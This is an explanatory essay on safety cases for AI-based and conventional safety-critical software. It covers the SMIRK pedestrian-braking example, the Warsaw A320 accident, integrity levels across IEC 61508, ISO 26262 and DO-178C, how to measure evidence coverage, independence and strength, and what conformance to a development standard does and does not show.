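# Coverage of safety evidence for AI-based systems: what following development guidelines shows, and what it leaves open

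## Safety cases, development standards and learned components

A safety-critical system, such as a car's brakes, an aircraft's flight controls or a chemical plant's emergency shutdown, can injure or kill people if it fails. Before it goes into use, its developers usually have to persuade a regulator, an assessor or a customer that it is safe enough. Many do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators there moved from checking compliance towards setting goals, and left developers to show how they had met them. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, but concede that robust evidence of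 their effectiveness as a form of regulation is lacking.

In a safety case, process evidence concerns how people developed the system, including their reviews, methods and competence. Product evidence concerns the system itself and includes test results, analyses and records of operation. Development standards and guidelines set out what developers should do and record, and conformance means meeting those requirements. The evidence and standards are meant to provide assurance, which is justified confidence that a claim about the system is true.

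The established standards were developed for software that programmers write line by line. A learned component, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images, instead gets its behaviour from training on data. This makes much of the usual evidence hard to produce and some of it impossible.

### A pedestrian detector, from hazard to safety case

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that stops a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, its data and a complete safety case for its learned component. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

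Borg and colleagues started from hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to harm in some conditions of use. A workshop identified two. The first is that SMIRK might miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. The second is that SMIRK might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. This can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

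The team derived a safety requirement for the whole system from the hazards: SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" addresses missed pedestrians and the "only if" addresses ghost braking. The team turned each half into a requirement on the learned component, which shall identify the pedestrian whenever the radar indicates a collision in less than four seconds, and shall reject false positives that do not resemble its training data. The numerical targets included an accuracy of 93% within 80 metres, a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres, and false positives on at most 0.1% of images.

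Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing the conditions in which they hold. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, for which its developers design it. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow: a single-lane rural road with clear markings, overhead sun, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

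The radar detects an object and the software calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector, a widely used type of neural network called YOLOv5. If the network detects a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is on the ground. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

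All the images came from the simulator. The team generated 4,928 scenes with eight human figures and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. They kept some figures, including the only child, out of training, and engineers who had not built the network used them for a final check. The detector and its filter for unfamiliar images scored 94.4% on accuracy within 80 metres, missed the pedestrian in 3.2% of images within 50 metres, and produced false positives on 0.015%. The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In the worse case, someone ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had barely slowed from 16 metres per second when it hit them.

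The safety case connects 34 items of evidence, from the hazard-based requirements to the test logs. It follows AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe.

The two collisions illustrate the difference between verification and validation. Verification checks a system against its requirements, while validation checks whether those requirements are enough for safety in real use. SMIRK passed all 25 encounters because the test plan required it to start braking but did not require the car to stop in time. Validation would need to establish whether that requirement is adequate when someone appears 20 metres ahead. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers both in its definition of safety validation. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) reproduces this definition as assurance, from examination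 and tests, that the safety goals "are sufficient and have been achieved".

Software can meet its specification exactly and still contribute to an accident. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) describes how this happened when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993. To prevent braking devices from deploying in mid-air, the software released the spoilers only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to one side on a very wet runway, so one gear carried no weight and the wheel on the ground slid without spinning up. The spoilers stayed shut, the aircraft ran off the runway, and two people died.

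### Integrity levels and three standards

Standards use integrity levels, which reflect how serious a failure would be and determine how rigorous development must be. For example, developers must take more care with a car's brakes than with its radio.

IEC 61508 is the general-purpose standard among the three that matter most here. It applies to electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and committees have based standards for machinery, process plants and nuclear power on it. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of risk reduction, from a factor of 10–100 at SIL 1 to 10,000–100,000 at SIL 4. In an example from an overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), a hazard would otherwise kill one person about every 10 years, and a SIL 1 function that cuts the risk 80-fold lengthens that interval to about 800 years.

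This kind of calculation suits hardware, which wears out at rates engineers can measure. Software fails because of mistakes in specifying, designing or changing it, and the same mistake produces the same failure whenever the circumstances recur. The IEC overview cites a study of 34 control-system incidents in which the primary cause was specification in 44% and design and implementation in 15%. For software, an integrity level therefore largely prescribes the methods used to develop it.

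ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its levels run from ASIL A, the least demanding, to ASIL D, and take into account whether the driver could control the vehicle. For this reason, ghost braking (braking when there is no real obstacle) deserves more weight than one might intuitively give it. ISO describes some of the requirements as technical and others as process requirements, which demonstrate an organisation's capability. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) counted 75 techniques in the part on software. How strongly the standard recommends each one depends on the ASIL. For error handling, for example, it makes no recommendation on independent parallel redundancy at ASIL A and B, recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D.

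DO-178C is guidance on how software aboard aircraft can satisfy the law. According to the summary of European rules in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), aircraft systems should safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable conditions. DO-178C sets objectives, suggests activities for meeting them, and describes the evidence that would show they had been met. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 20-115D*, DO-178C is an acceptable means of compliance, and a developer who uses it should satisfy every objective for the software's assigned level.

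### The 4+1 principles

The three documents use different terms, recommend different techniques and set their levels differently. Hawkins and colleagues nevertheless found four common principles in them, plus one that governs how thoroughly to apply the others, hence the name "4+1".

| Principle | What developers have to show | A typical measure for programmed software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Valid requirements | The safety requirements address the ways the software could contribute to hazards | Fault tree analysis, which works back from a hazard to the failures that could cause it |
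| 2. Preserved intent | Each more detailed requirement keeps the intent of the one above it | Traceable links between levels, with a review of each step |
| 3. Satisfied requirements | The software does what the safety requirements demand | Tests against each requirement, sometimes with mathematical proof |
| 4. Control of hazardous behaviour | Developers have found and dealt with dangers that the design or mistakes in it introduced | Analysis of the ways the software could fail, and the effects |
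| 4+1. Proportionate confidence | Confidence in the other four matches the software's contribution to risk | Integrity levels |

The Warsaw landing was a failure to preserve intent. Hawkins and colleagues use a 2005 incident on a Boeing 777 to illustrate hazardous behaviour that nobody asked for. The aircraft's software had correctly stopped using a faulty accelerometer, but a restart cleared the record of the fault. When the backup failed years later, the software went back to using the faulty accelerometer, and the autopilot began to behave dangerously.

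### What changes when the component is learned

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, argue that gaps in assurance must close before autonomous AI-based systems can match the integrity of conventional ones. Assurance for a pedestrian detector has gaps under every principle, some wider than others.

Hazard analysis still works fairly well for learned components. A missed pedestrian is a hazard whether the software was programmed or trained, and developers can trace the requirement "identify pedestrians" to it. Hazards that involve no malfunction are harder to cover. ISO 26262 defines hazards in terms of malfunctioning behaviour, and the scope of its part on hazard analysis, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), excludes nominal performance, meaning how well the system does its job when nothing has failed.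 A detector can run exactly as built and still miss a pedestrian. *PCICF* (2025) takes an example from ISO 21448, a companion standard on such shortfalls, in which detection algorithms ignore a skateboard because it moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. Salay and colleagues add the hazard of a driver who stops watching the road because the assistance seems more capable than it is.

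The conventional approach breaks down when developers try to preserve intent. With ordinary software, a team would refine "identify pedestrians" into ever more detailed requirements until a programmer could write the code. Nobody knows how to finish that refinement. Salay and colleagues argue that rules can only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that examples have to supply the rest. A rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall will remove some false alarms, but it will not detect pedestrians. So developers use a training set in place of the missing specification, and a training set is always incomplete. Vidot and colleagues make the same point about a system that recognises runways. No text or model could define every way a runway might look, so developers collect images, perhaps millions, and hope that the data will complete the requirements. Where SMIRK's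 developers could be explicit, they set narrow requirements that cover only upright pedestrians and exclude someone lying in the road.

Traceability also fails between requirements and implementation. Aviation practice requires links in both directions between requirements and code, so that developers can justify every line. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million parameters learned in training. One of its requirements is to identify pedestrians of any size, but no one can tell which parameters implement that requirement.

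Showing that the detector satisfies its requirements becomes a matter of statistics, because some errors remain after training. A limit of 7% on misses already concedes this. Vidot and colleagues give the general form of guarantee that learning theory can offer:

Pr( |r − r̂| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here r is the error rate over all possible inputs, r̂ is the error rate on the training sample, ε is a margin that depends on sample size and model complexity, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Bounds of this type assume that inputs in use follow the same distribution as the sample, which is a strong assumption for a car on public roads.

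Average error rates can also hide clusters of misses. By the counts that Borg and colleagues report, the detector with its filter missed the pedestrian in about 2% of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, two or more would fall within five consecutive images about 0.4% of the time, but the observed figure was 2.3%. This clustering matters more for the pedestrian than the average does, because one missed image loses a tenth of a second, while a run of them can use up the whole braking distance. The requirement as written allows such lapses in 1% of sequences, but the table of results applies a limit of 3%, so the observed 2.3% passes in the table even though it fails the written requirement.

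Unintended hazardous behaviour is harder to look for in a neural network because reading the parameters reveals so little. Vidot and colleagues warn that training can introduce such behaviour, for instance through mislabelled data, and that the usual development activities can neither measure nor prevent it. One response is to surround the network with protective checks. SMIRK's filter for unfamiliar images cut false positives within 80 metres, which can cause ghost braking, from 0.21% of images to 0.015%, but it raised the miss rate for pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. Parts of an earlier safety assessment may also not carry over after retraining because, as Salay and colleagues point out, even the same training data can yield a structurally different network.

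The remaining issue is proportionate confidence. Higher integrity levels largely call for stricter methods, some of which are meaningless for a neural network, such as Salay and colleagues' example of a coding rule against using one variable name for several things. Black-box tests still apply unchanged. For high integrity levels, Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better training data alone could make the error rate low enough, and they would require safeguards such as redundant detectors with different models and training sets. SMIRK's miss rate is also not directly comparable with the SIL bands, because it is measured per image, whereas the bands concern a complete safety function at the moment it is needed. Converting one into the other would require knowing how misses cluster within an encounter. Newer guidelines, including ISO/PAS 8800, address learned components directly.

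The standards are still useful for such components, and a safety case does not replace them. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, described some people who treat compliance with a standard as enough for confidence, and others who rely on constructing an assurance case (the general term for an argument like a safety case) and ignore the experience that standards contain. Kelly thought it sensible to combine the two. Anyone who assesses a system like SMIRK therefore has to check both whether the developers followed the guidelines and whether the resulting evidence covers what could go wrong, since neither implies the other.

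## What it means for evidence to cover a safety claim

In software testing, coverage usually means the share of a program that the tests have run. In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly extended the term to all kinds of safety evidence. They define coverage as the proportion of a safety goal that the evidence addresses, where a goal is a claim that the safety case has to support. They also define relevance, the extent to which evidence directly addresses the goal, and independence, the extent to which several items of evidence for one goal follow different approaches.

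Their example is software that must deliver its output on time. It can do so only if the resources it depends on, such as input-output buffers and device registers, are available. If the software depends on four resources and an analysis examines two of them, the analysis covers 50% of the goal.

A second analysis that also examines two resources brings the total to 100% only if it examines the other two. The total is 75% if the analyses have one resource in common, and it stays at 50% if they examine the same pair. Nobody can tell which case applies from the two percentages alone. Weaver and colleagues therefore want developers to identify all the related components in what they call a coverage structure, which makes overlaps and gaps visible.

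### Counting against a reference set

The general form of the calculation is:

coverage = (items in the reference set that the evidence addresses) ÷ (all items in the reference set)

The reference set is the list of things to count against, which in the example is the four resources. When two bodies of evidence, A and B, bear on the same goal, items that both address should count only once:

coverage(A or B) = coverage(A) + coverage(B) − coverage(A and B)

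This formula weights every item equally, so an analysis that omits the buffer most likely to overflow gets the same score as one that omits a register that has never caused a problem.

Someone also has to decide what the items are and when the evidence has addressed one. The testing company imbus reproduces a standard glossary definition of coverage as the degree to which a test suite has exercised "specified coverage items", so a figure such as 95% has no meaning until a developer specifies those items. Whether the evidence has addressed an item is often a matter of judgement too. Many safety cases use the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing claims and evidence as a diagram. According to *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), such notations leave the scope of each piece of evidence to the analyst. The paper proposes computing which claims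 the evidence addresses, and its method never carries evidence over from one deployment to another.

Coverage can also reach 100% because the reference set is incomplete. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a simplified safety case for an insulin pump. The developers' hazard log lists three hazards: dangerously low blood sugar, dangerously high blood sugar and infection. A safety case that addresses all three covers 100% of the log. The developers then learn from experience with other pumps that patients can have allergic reactions to the materials. Once the log includes that hazard, the same evidence for the same pump covers three hazards out of four, or 75%.

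An earlier version of the example, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, also lists electric shock. The evidence for the original three hazards would cover 60% of that list of five. Both pumps are hypothetical, but a real pump would have the same problem, because counting how many hazards in a log are covered cannot reveal a hazard that the log omits. Hawkins therefore asks for a separate argument about how the developers compiled the log, and for a way to report new hazards once patients are using the pump.

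### Four reference sets for one detector

Developers can measure how much the evidence for a learned component covers by counting guideline clauses, internal elements of the software, operating conditions or hazards. Each count measures a different kind of coverage. Counting clauses shows how much of the guideline the developers followed, while counting operating conditions shows how much of the operational design domain (ODD) they tested.

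A count of internal elements shows which parts of the software the tests exercised. In ordinary code, the parts they missed can be informative. NASA's software engineering handbook gives four explanations for code that no test has reached: a requirement is missing, a test is missing, the code is dead, or the code is for another configuration. An engineer has to trace the code to a requirement to choose between them. Nobody can do that with a single neuron, so an unexercised neuron is much harder to interpret.

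The same tests can cover much of one reference set and little of another. Suppose a team tests a pedestrian detector on 1,000 photographs, each showing an adult pedestrian on a road in daylight and clear weather. The numbers here are invented.

| Reference set | Items in the set | Items the tests address | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline clauses about testing | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Neurons, if one photograph that activates a neuron is enough to count it | 5,000 | 4,800 | 96% |
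| Operating conditions: three kinds of light, each with four kinds of weather | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| Hazards: missed pedestrians and ghost braking | 2 | 1 | 50% |

If a developer reported only the first two rows, the report would be true, but a reader could still think the team had tested the detector thoroughly. The hazard score is 50% because every photograph contains a pedestrian, so the tests never check whether the detector reports a pedestrian on an empty road.

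Weaver and colleagues think developers should use hazards to decide what to count when measuring coverage. They note that MC/DC, an aviation criterion for how thoroughly tests exercise the logic of each decision in the code, is not stated in terms of hazards. They would rather ask whether developers have analysed every component that could cause the hazard. If the hazard is that software fails to act, for instance, the analysis would include paths through the code that never call the relevant function and circumstances in which the computer never runs the component. This works for code because an engineer can trace the causes of a failure. Nobody can list the neurons that would make a neural network fail to detect a child, so hazard-directed evidence for neural networks has to come mostly from their behaviour under different conditions.

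A coverage percentage can be calculated for almost any list, including lists with little bearing on safety. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) reports on an AI system that drafts assurance cases for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The 70 drafts contained 356 entries for evidence, of which 307 had a link to a technical document. The paper calls this 86.2% "citation coverage" and notes that it measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct or the case valid. The system also generated the 356 entries itself, so a draft that left out half of the necessary evidence could still score 100% if every remaining entry had a link.

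### Representativeness and strength

Test results are a good guide to performance in use only if the tests are representative, meaning that their distribution of cases closely matches the distribution met in use. High coverage does not ensure this, even with a complete and sensible reference set. Suppose an ODD has only two conditions, day and dusk, and a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at dusk. A test set with 950 day images and 50 dusk images covers both conditions, and the expected miss rate on it is 1.95%. If a quarter of real encounters happen at dusk, the miss rate in use will be 5.75%, almost three times as high.

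A representative sample can also have poor coverage. If fog is present 0.1% of the time, a random sample of 1,000 independent images from ordinary driving has a 37% chance of containing no fog. Developers who want to test the detector in fog have to collect images of fog deliberately, which makes the test set less representative. If they know how often each condition occurs, they can correct for this by weighting the error rate for each condition by its frequency.

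Coverage also doesn't measure strength, or how well the evidence addresses each item. Dusk counts as covered whether the test includes one dusk image or ten. But the detector above, which misses a fifth of pedestrians at dusk, has an 80% chance of getting through a test without a miss if it includes one dusk image, and an 11% chance if it includes ten independent ones.

More images will not help if the test itself is flawed. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues note that the test cases may not fully capture the safety requirements, the expected answers may be wrong, or the testers may have accidentally tested a different version of the system. SMIRK's simulated encounters had a related weakness, since they tested whether the car started braking on time but not whether it stopped.

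Published safety cases often give readers too little information to judge how strong they are. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies of safety cases and structured safety arguments, most of them about AI. One weakness it describes is that authors cite evaluation results without stating quality criteria or making the results traceable.

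### Independence

A second piece of evidence adds little if the same mistake could have undermined both. Weaver and colleagues compare this to common-cause failures, in which one fault disables a component and its backup together. For example, two analyses of a program may rely on the same incorrect diagram of how control passes through the code.

Weaver and colleagues distinguish two kinds of independence. Evidence is conceptually independent when it comes from methods based on different theories, such as running a program and analysing its code without running it. It is mechanistically independent when the theory is the same but the implementation differs, as when engineers run tests on a development computer and again on the hardware that will go into the aircraft. Weaver and colleagues consider conceptual independence more valuable. They would require at least two conceptually independent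 items of evidence for any safety-critical goal, instead of using integrity levels.

This standard is demanding for a pedestrian detector. Two sets of photographs from different teams are at best mechanistically independent, because both rely on testing the detector with examples. Two sets from one simulator may lack even that independence, since the simulator could render every pedestrian unrealistically sharp and inflate the detector's results in both sets. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI systems that act in the physical world, likewise advises against pooling evidence without considering dependence, common causes of failure, and differences in the conditions for which each item is valid.

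A limited budget can require a trade-off between coverage and independence, because an extra test increases coverage only if it addresses something new, while an independent check has to address something that other evidence has already addressed.

### Direct, backing and reinforcement evidence

Weaver and colleagues divide evidence into three types according to its relevance:

- **Direct evidence** shows that the software meets the safety goal. If the goal is that a calculation always finishes in time, an analysis of its longest possible running time is direct evidence.
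- **Backing evidence** shows that the direct evidence is sound. Examples are records showing that the engineers analysed the version they delivered, and that they were competent to do so.
- **Reinforcement evidence** supports extending the direct evidence to a more demanding goal than it could meet alone. Weaver and colleagues give the example of safety records from systems already in service.

They expect every goal at the bottom of a safety argument to have both direct and backing evidence. Reinforcement is needed only when these two are too weak.

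Process evidence is normally backing evidence. Suppose a safety claim states that a detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. A measured miss rate of 3.2% supports the claim directly. If qualified engineers who had not built the network ran the test, that is a reason to trust the 3.2%. Without the measurement, their qualifications and independence would not show how many pedestrians the detector misses. Evidence of a bad process, however, can invalidate an existing test result. *Combining Software Evidence* (Weaver, Despotou and colleagues) assesses the trustworthiness of an item of evidence by the level of review, the quality of the tools and the competence of the people involved. If those people applied the method to the wrong version, the item has no value as evidence. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and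 colleagues, 2014) similarly treats tools, techniques and experience as secondary factors that can affect an assessor's confidence.

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues build this distinction into the structure of a safety case by putting claims about the system and its parts in a safety argument, and most claims about development artefacts, such as test plans and tools, in a separate confidence argument. In their view, mixing the two produces long, rambling cases in which weaknesses are easy to miss. Their rule also gives a practical test for when it is unclear which kind of claim a piece of evidence supports, which is to write out the claim and check whether it is about the system or about something the developers used to build or assess it.

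An audit of data labels is one such case. Suppose the labels on a set of test images mark 1,000 pedestrians, and the detector missed 60 of them. Its miss rate is 6%, within the 7% limit. Auditors then find 20 unlabelled pedestrians, all of whom the detector also missed. The corrected miss rate is 80 out of 1,020, or 7.8%, so the detector fails. For the claim about missed pedestrians, the audit is backing evidence, because it concerns whether the measurement can be trusted. If the developers also claimed that their annotators labelled at least 99% of pedestrians, the audit is direct evidence against that claim, since about 2% had no label.

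*Elaborating the Concept of Evidence in Safety Cases* (Sun and Kelly, 2012) separates the source data of evidence from the minimal assertions that people draw from it. The audit records are source data, from which the developers can draw one assertion about the labels and another about the reliability of the miss rate. Calling the audit direct or backing evidence makes little sense until someone has specified the assertion and the claim it is meant to support.

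A review of the training set is harder to classify. If the reviewers find that it contains no children, this is direct evidence about the data, but it does not establish that the detector misses children, because a network can recognise things that were absent from its training. The review is not necessarily backing evidence for the test results either. If the detector finds 97% of the children in a sound and separate test, that result remains valid however poor the training data were. The review becomes backing evidence if it also checks whether the training set contains any test images, since a network may do well on those simply because it was trained on them. Otherwise, it is mainly useful for suggesting where the detector might be weak and which tests to run next.

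The word "review" can cause confusion because one review can produce both process evidence and product evidence. A record that three engineers reviewed the code on a certain date is process evidence. Their finding, in the same document, that one path through the code never calls the braking function is product evidence.

Records from the road can also change type. They are direct evidence about the version of the detector in use at the time. After the developers retrain it, the records can at most reinforce the evidence for the new version, and only if the developers can argue that the two versions behave alike.

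### Judging evidence by the claim it serves

Standards such as IEC 61508 list the kinds of evidence that suit each integrity level. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, find these lists useful but object that they rarely give a reason for producing a particular item. Without that reason, nobody can tell whether the item is sufficient. They conclude that whether evidence is sufficient depends on the specific claim it is meant to support, and they propose asking whether this type of evidence can support the claim, whether this particular item can, and whether the item is trustworthy enough.

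A safety claim might be that a detector finds pedestrians at dusk. Testing suits this claim because it shows what the detector does with each image, although the test images may not include the ones that would make it fail. A review can look for mistakes in the design but cannot directly show that the detector works. Experience on the road can reveal errors, but those roads may differ from the ones where the new system will operate.

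The second question is about coverage. A test of the right type may still omit dusk images or use the wrong version of the software. Hawkins and Kelly also ask about depth, meaning whether the evidence is at the same level of detail as the claim. For instance, tests of a complete braking system may not support a claim about the detector alone, because the radar could have compensated for the detector's mistakes.

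To answer the third question, Hawkins and Kelly consider how each part of the process that produced the evidence could have gone wrong. The testers might lack the necessary skills, the developers might have done the testing themselves, or a tool might report a pass when the software had failed. Each possibility that matters needs a piece of backing evidence, which gives developers a reason to collect particular process evidence and leave out the rest. Hawkins and Kelly report encouraging results from case studies but don't compare their method with ordinary practice. Weaver and colleagues say their own framework still needs validation. The case for both methods therefore rests mainly on their logic, and neither paper shows that they make systems safer.

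When the evidence falls short, developers can add evidence of a different type, provide backing for what they have, or change the claim. Changing the claim also changes the reference set. In the invented example with 12 operating conditions, limiting the claim to daylight would leave four conditions and raise coverage from 8% to 25%. Limiting the claim further, to clear daylight, would raise coverage to 100% without any new tests. Hawkins and Kelly accept such changes but warn that the higher-level claims may then lose their support. A claim about clear daylight can support the safety of a car that disables the system in rain and darkness. If the car leaves the system running at night, the developers still need evidence for the conditions they removed.

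## What following a development standard does and does not show

When developers cite a standard as evidence of safety, they rely on an argument that they seldom write out. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, drew on a 2014 workshop about whether standards for safety-critical software work, and they note that this argument is often left implicit. Written out, it has four premises:

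1. The standard addresses the ways in which this kind of system goes wrong.
2. The developers met its requirements.
3. They met them competently, and not only on paper.
4. Meeting them makes dangerous faults rare enough.

The conclusion is that the system is acceptably safe. It needs all four premises, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

### Whether the standard addresses the right dangers

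Many software standards mainly address correctness, meaning whether the software behaves as specified. Graydon and Holloway give DO-178C as an example. Its objectives are meant to show that the delivered software meets its requirements, and safety analysis is outside its scope. A team could therefore meet every objective while implementing a dangerous requirement.

The 1993 Warsaw landing illustrates the danger. The A320's software had to keep two braking devices from deploying in mid-air: the spoilers, which are wing panels that destroy lift, and the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers would extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears had compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on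 each, or if the wheels on both gears were turning faster than 72 knots. (The 12 tons that Hawkins and colleagues give for each gear is roughly the combined load on both.) The reversers would deploy only if both shock absorbers had compressed, regardless of wheel speed.

Other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and the tower reported a wind from the right. The crew added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as the flight manual required, and banked right to counter the crosswind. But a weather front was crossing the airport, and by touchdown they had a tailwind of about 18 knots. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway. The aircraft was moving so fast that its wings still carried much of its weight, and the left gear touched down nine seconds later. The wheel-speed condition could not be met during those seconds because it also required both gears.

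In that time the aircraft covered 755 metres of a 2,800-metre runway without spoilers or reverse thrust, and the pilot found that the wheel brakes did not work either. The flight recorder shows that the spoilers were fully open two seconds after the left gear touched down, although short accounts of the accident sometimes say that they stayed shut. By then it was too late to stop on the runway. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond, and two of the 70 people on board died.

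The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. After the left gear touched down, the aircraft slowed by an average of about 1.95 metres per second every second. If it had slowed at that rate from the first contact, it would have stopped after about 2,730 metres, just before the end of the runway. That margin is too thin to show that earlier braking would have prevented the accident, but the estimate suggests that the nine-second delay mattered a great deal.

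The requirement was one of several causes. The commission found that the crew had overlooked a cockpit display showing a tailwind above the aircraft's limit, and had not checked whether the runway was long enough for their higher speed. They also tried to brake when they should have taken off again for another attempt. Heavy rain and worn tyres made the wheels slide on a layer of water.

In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) see the same pattern in later accidents. An A320 overran a runway at São Paulo in 2007 after the pilot moved only one of the two thrust levers into reverse. The software was required to keep both reversers shut unless both levers were in idle or reverse. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor call requirements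 the weak link in avionics software.

Defenders of DO-178C can answer that it was never meant to do this alone. Kelly, in *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, points out that a companion document, ARP4754A, covers whether the requirements passed to the software team are valid. The Warsaw aircraft also dated from 1990, two years before DO-178B, so its accident doesn't test either version. This is fair, but it means developers have to cite the whole set of standards. Even then, someone reviewing the A320's requirement would have had to imagine a fast, banked landing with a tailwind on a flooded runway, a combination that Kelly concedes might not have seemed credible beforehand.

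Including a hazard analysis in the standard does not fully solve the problem either. The one in ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. Graydon and Holloway observe that the standard's requirements would apply to an electronic stability control system if a manufacturer fitted one, although the decision whether to fit one might matter more for safety.

Standards also reflect mistakes made in earlier systems. Graydon and Holloway cite a rule against most backward branches, which are jumps to an earlier point in a program. The rule may have prevented errors in assembly language, but it does not apply to software in most high-level languages. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, argue that checking conformance works well for mature designs whose risks engineers already understand. By that reasoning, conformance is weakest as evidence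 of safety for new technology, including learned components.

### Whether the developers met the requirements

Judging whether a developer has conformed to a standard is often subjective. Fenton and Neil found more than 250 software engineering standards and complained that many of the requirements in them were too imprecise to determine conformance objectively. In their view, such documents were at best guidelines. For instance, a requirement to review the specification does not specify how thorough the review must be. Graydon and Holloway mention anecdotes about lenient assessors, and two participants in their workshop questioned whether it is practical to assess conformance at all.

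Some of this looseness is deliberate. One British defence standard applies to everything from soldiers' personal equipment to aircraft carriers, and no precise list of methods could suit both. DO-178C lets developers propose alternative methods if the certifiers agree, so that the guidance does not prevent the use of better techniques.

Because of this flexibility, two teams can both conform to the standard while doing quite different things. Graydon and Holloway call each combination of methods a recipe, and suggest that a recipe's effectiveness might be at least as interesting as the standard's. A bare statement of conformance leaves out the recipe, so an assessor who wants to know what the developers achieved needs to know which methods they used and what they applied them to.

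Bought-in certified components pose another difficulty, because their manufacturers did not know where they would be used. Guerra and Hinde, in *The Role of Certification in the Safety Demonstration of COTS EDDs*, discuss off-the-shelf digital instruments for nuclear plants, such as temperature sensors. Certification may be based on the assumption that a device is safe if it stops working when it detects a fault. That assumption is wrong in a plant where safety depends on the device staying available. Even if the manufacturer met every clause of the standard, someone still has to show that the device suits the application.

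### Whether they met them competently

Guerra and Hinde work for Adelard, a consultancy that assesses such instruments. They report finding significant weaknesses in the development process of a system that had an IEC 61508 certificate for SIL 3. One manufacturer, Rosemount, called Adelard's assessment one of the most rigorous audits it had experienced, because the auditors wanted proof that the company's processes were effective as well as that staff had followed them. Guerra and Hinde say other manufacturers with certified devices typically respond the same way. They also complain that certification reports rarely explain how the assessors reached their conclusions.

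This is evidence that a device can have a certificate despite a weak process, but not that this happens often. Guerra and Hinde don't say how many devices they assessed or how many had serious weaknesses, and Adelard has a commercial interest in the deeper assessments they recommend.

Kelly warns against using standards "as a talisman of confidence". For example, one team reviewing requirements might spend two days asking whether each requirement would still make sense in bad weather, while another checks the numbering and signs the form. Both can file a record of the review, but that record matters as backing evidence only if the reviewers did the work well.

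Independent checks can make it harder for developers to complete a standard's paperwork without doing the work it describes. Standards call for more independence at higher integrity levels, and British nuclear regulators expect a team independent of the supplier to examine the finished software and the test programme. These checks cost money and also depend on competent people, but they give an assessor a reason to believe that the developers did the work.

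Some doubt will remain, and developers' claims should reflect it. Guerra and Hinde describe an experiment in which experts reviewed a system meant to reach SIL 2. When asked how confident they were that it had reached SIL 2, the experts decided to treat it as SIL 1. IEC 61508 requires hardware failure-rate data to have a confidence level of at least 70%, but it has no corresponding requirement for an assessor's confidence in a software SIL.

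### From rigour to failure rates

Even if a standard addresses the right dangers and a competent team has met all its requirements, the argument still has to establish that dangerous faults are rare enough. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) write in *Software safety* that this step involves a large "inductive gap". An inductive argument makes its conclusion probable without guaranteeing it, and the gap here is between following good development practice and achieving the failure rate the system needs.

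When systems engineers allocate safety requirements, they give the software team a target rate for dangerous failures. A SIL 4 function that operates continuously should fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, and a SIL 1 function less than once in 100,000 hours. The software team usually cannot measure rates that low before release, so it returns a record of the methods it used. Habli and colleagues say that this record may comfort regulators but has little relevance to the safety of the overall system.

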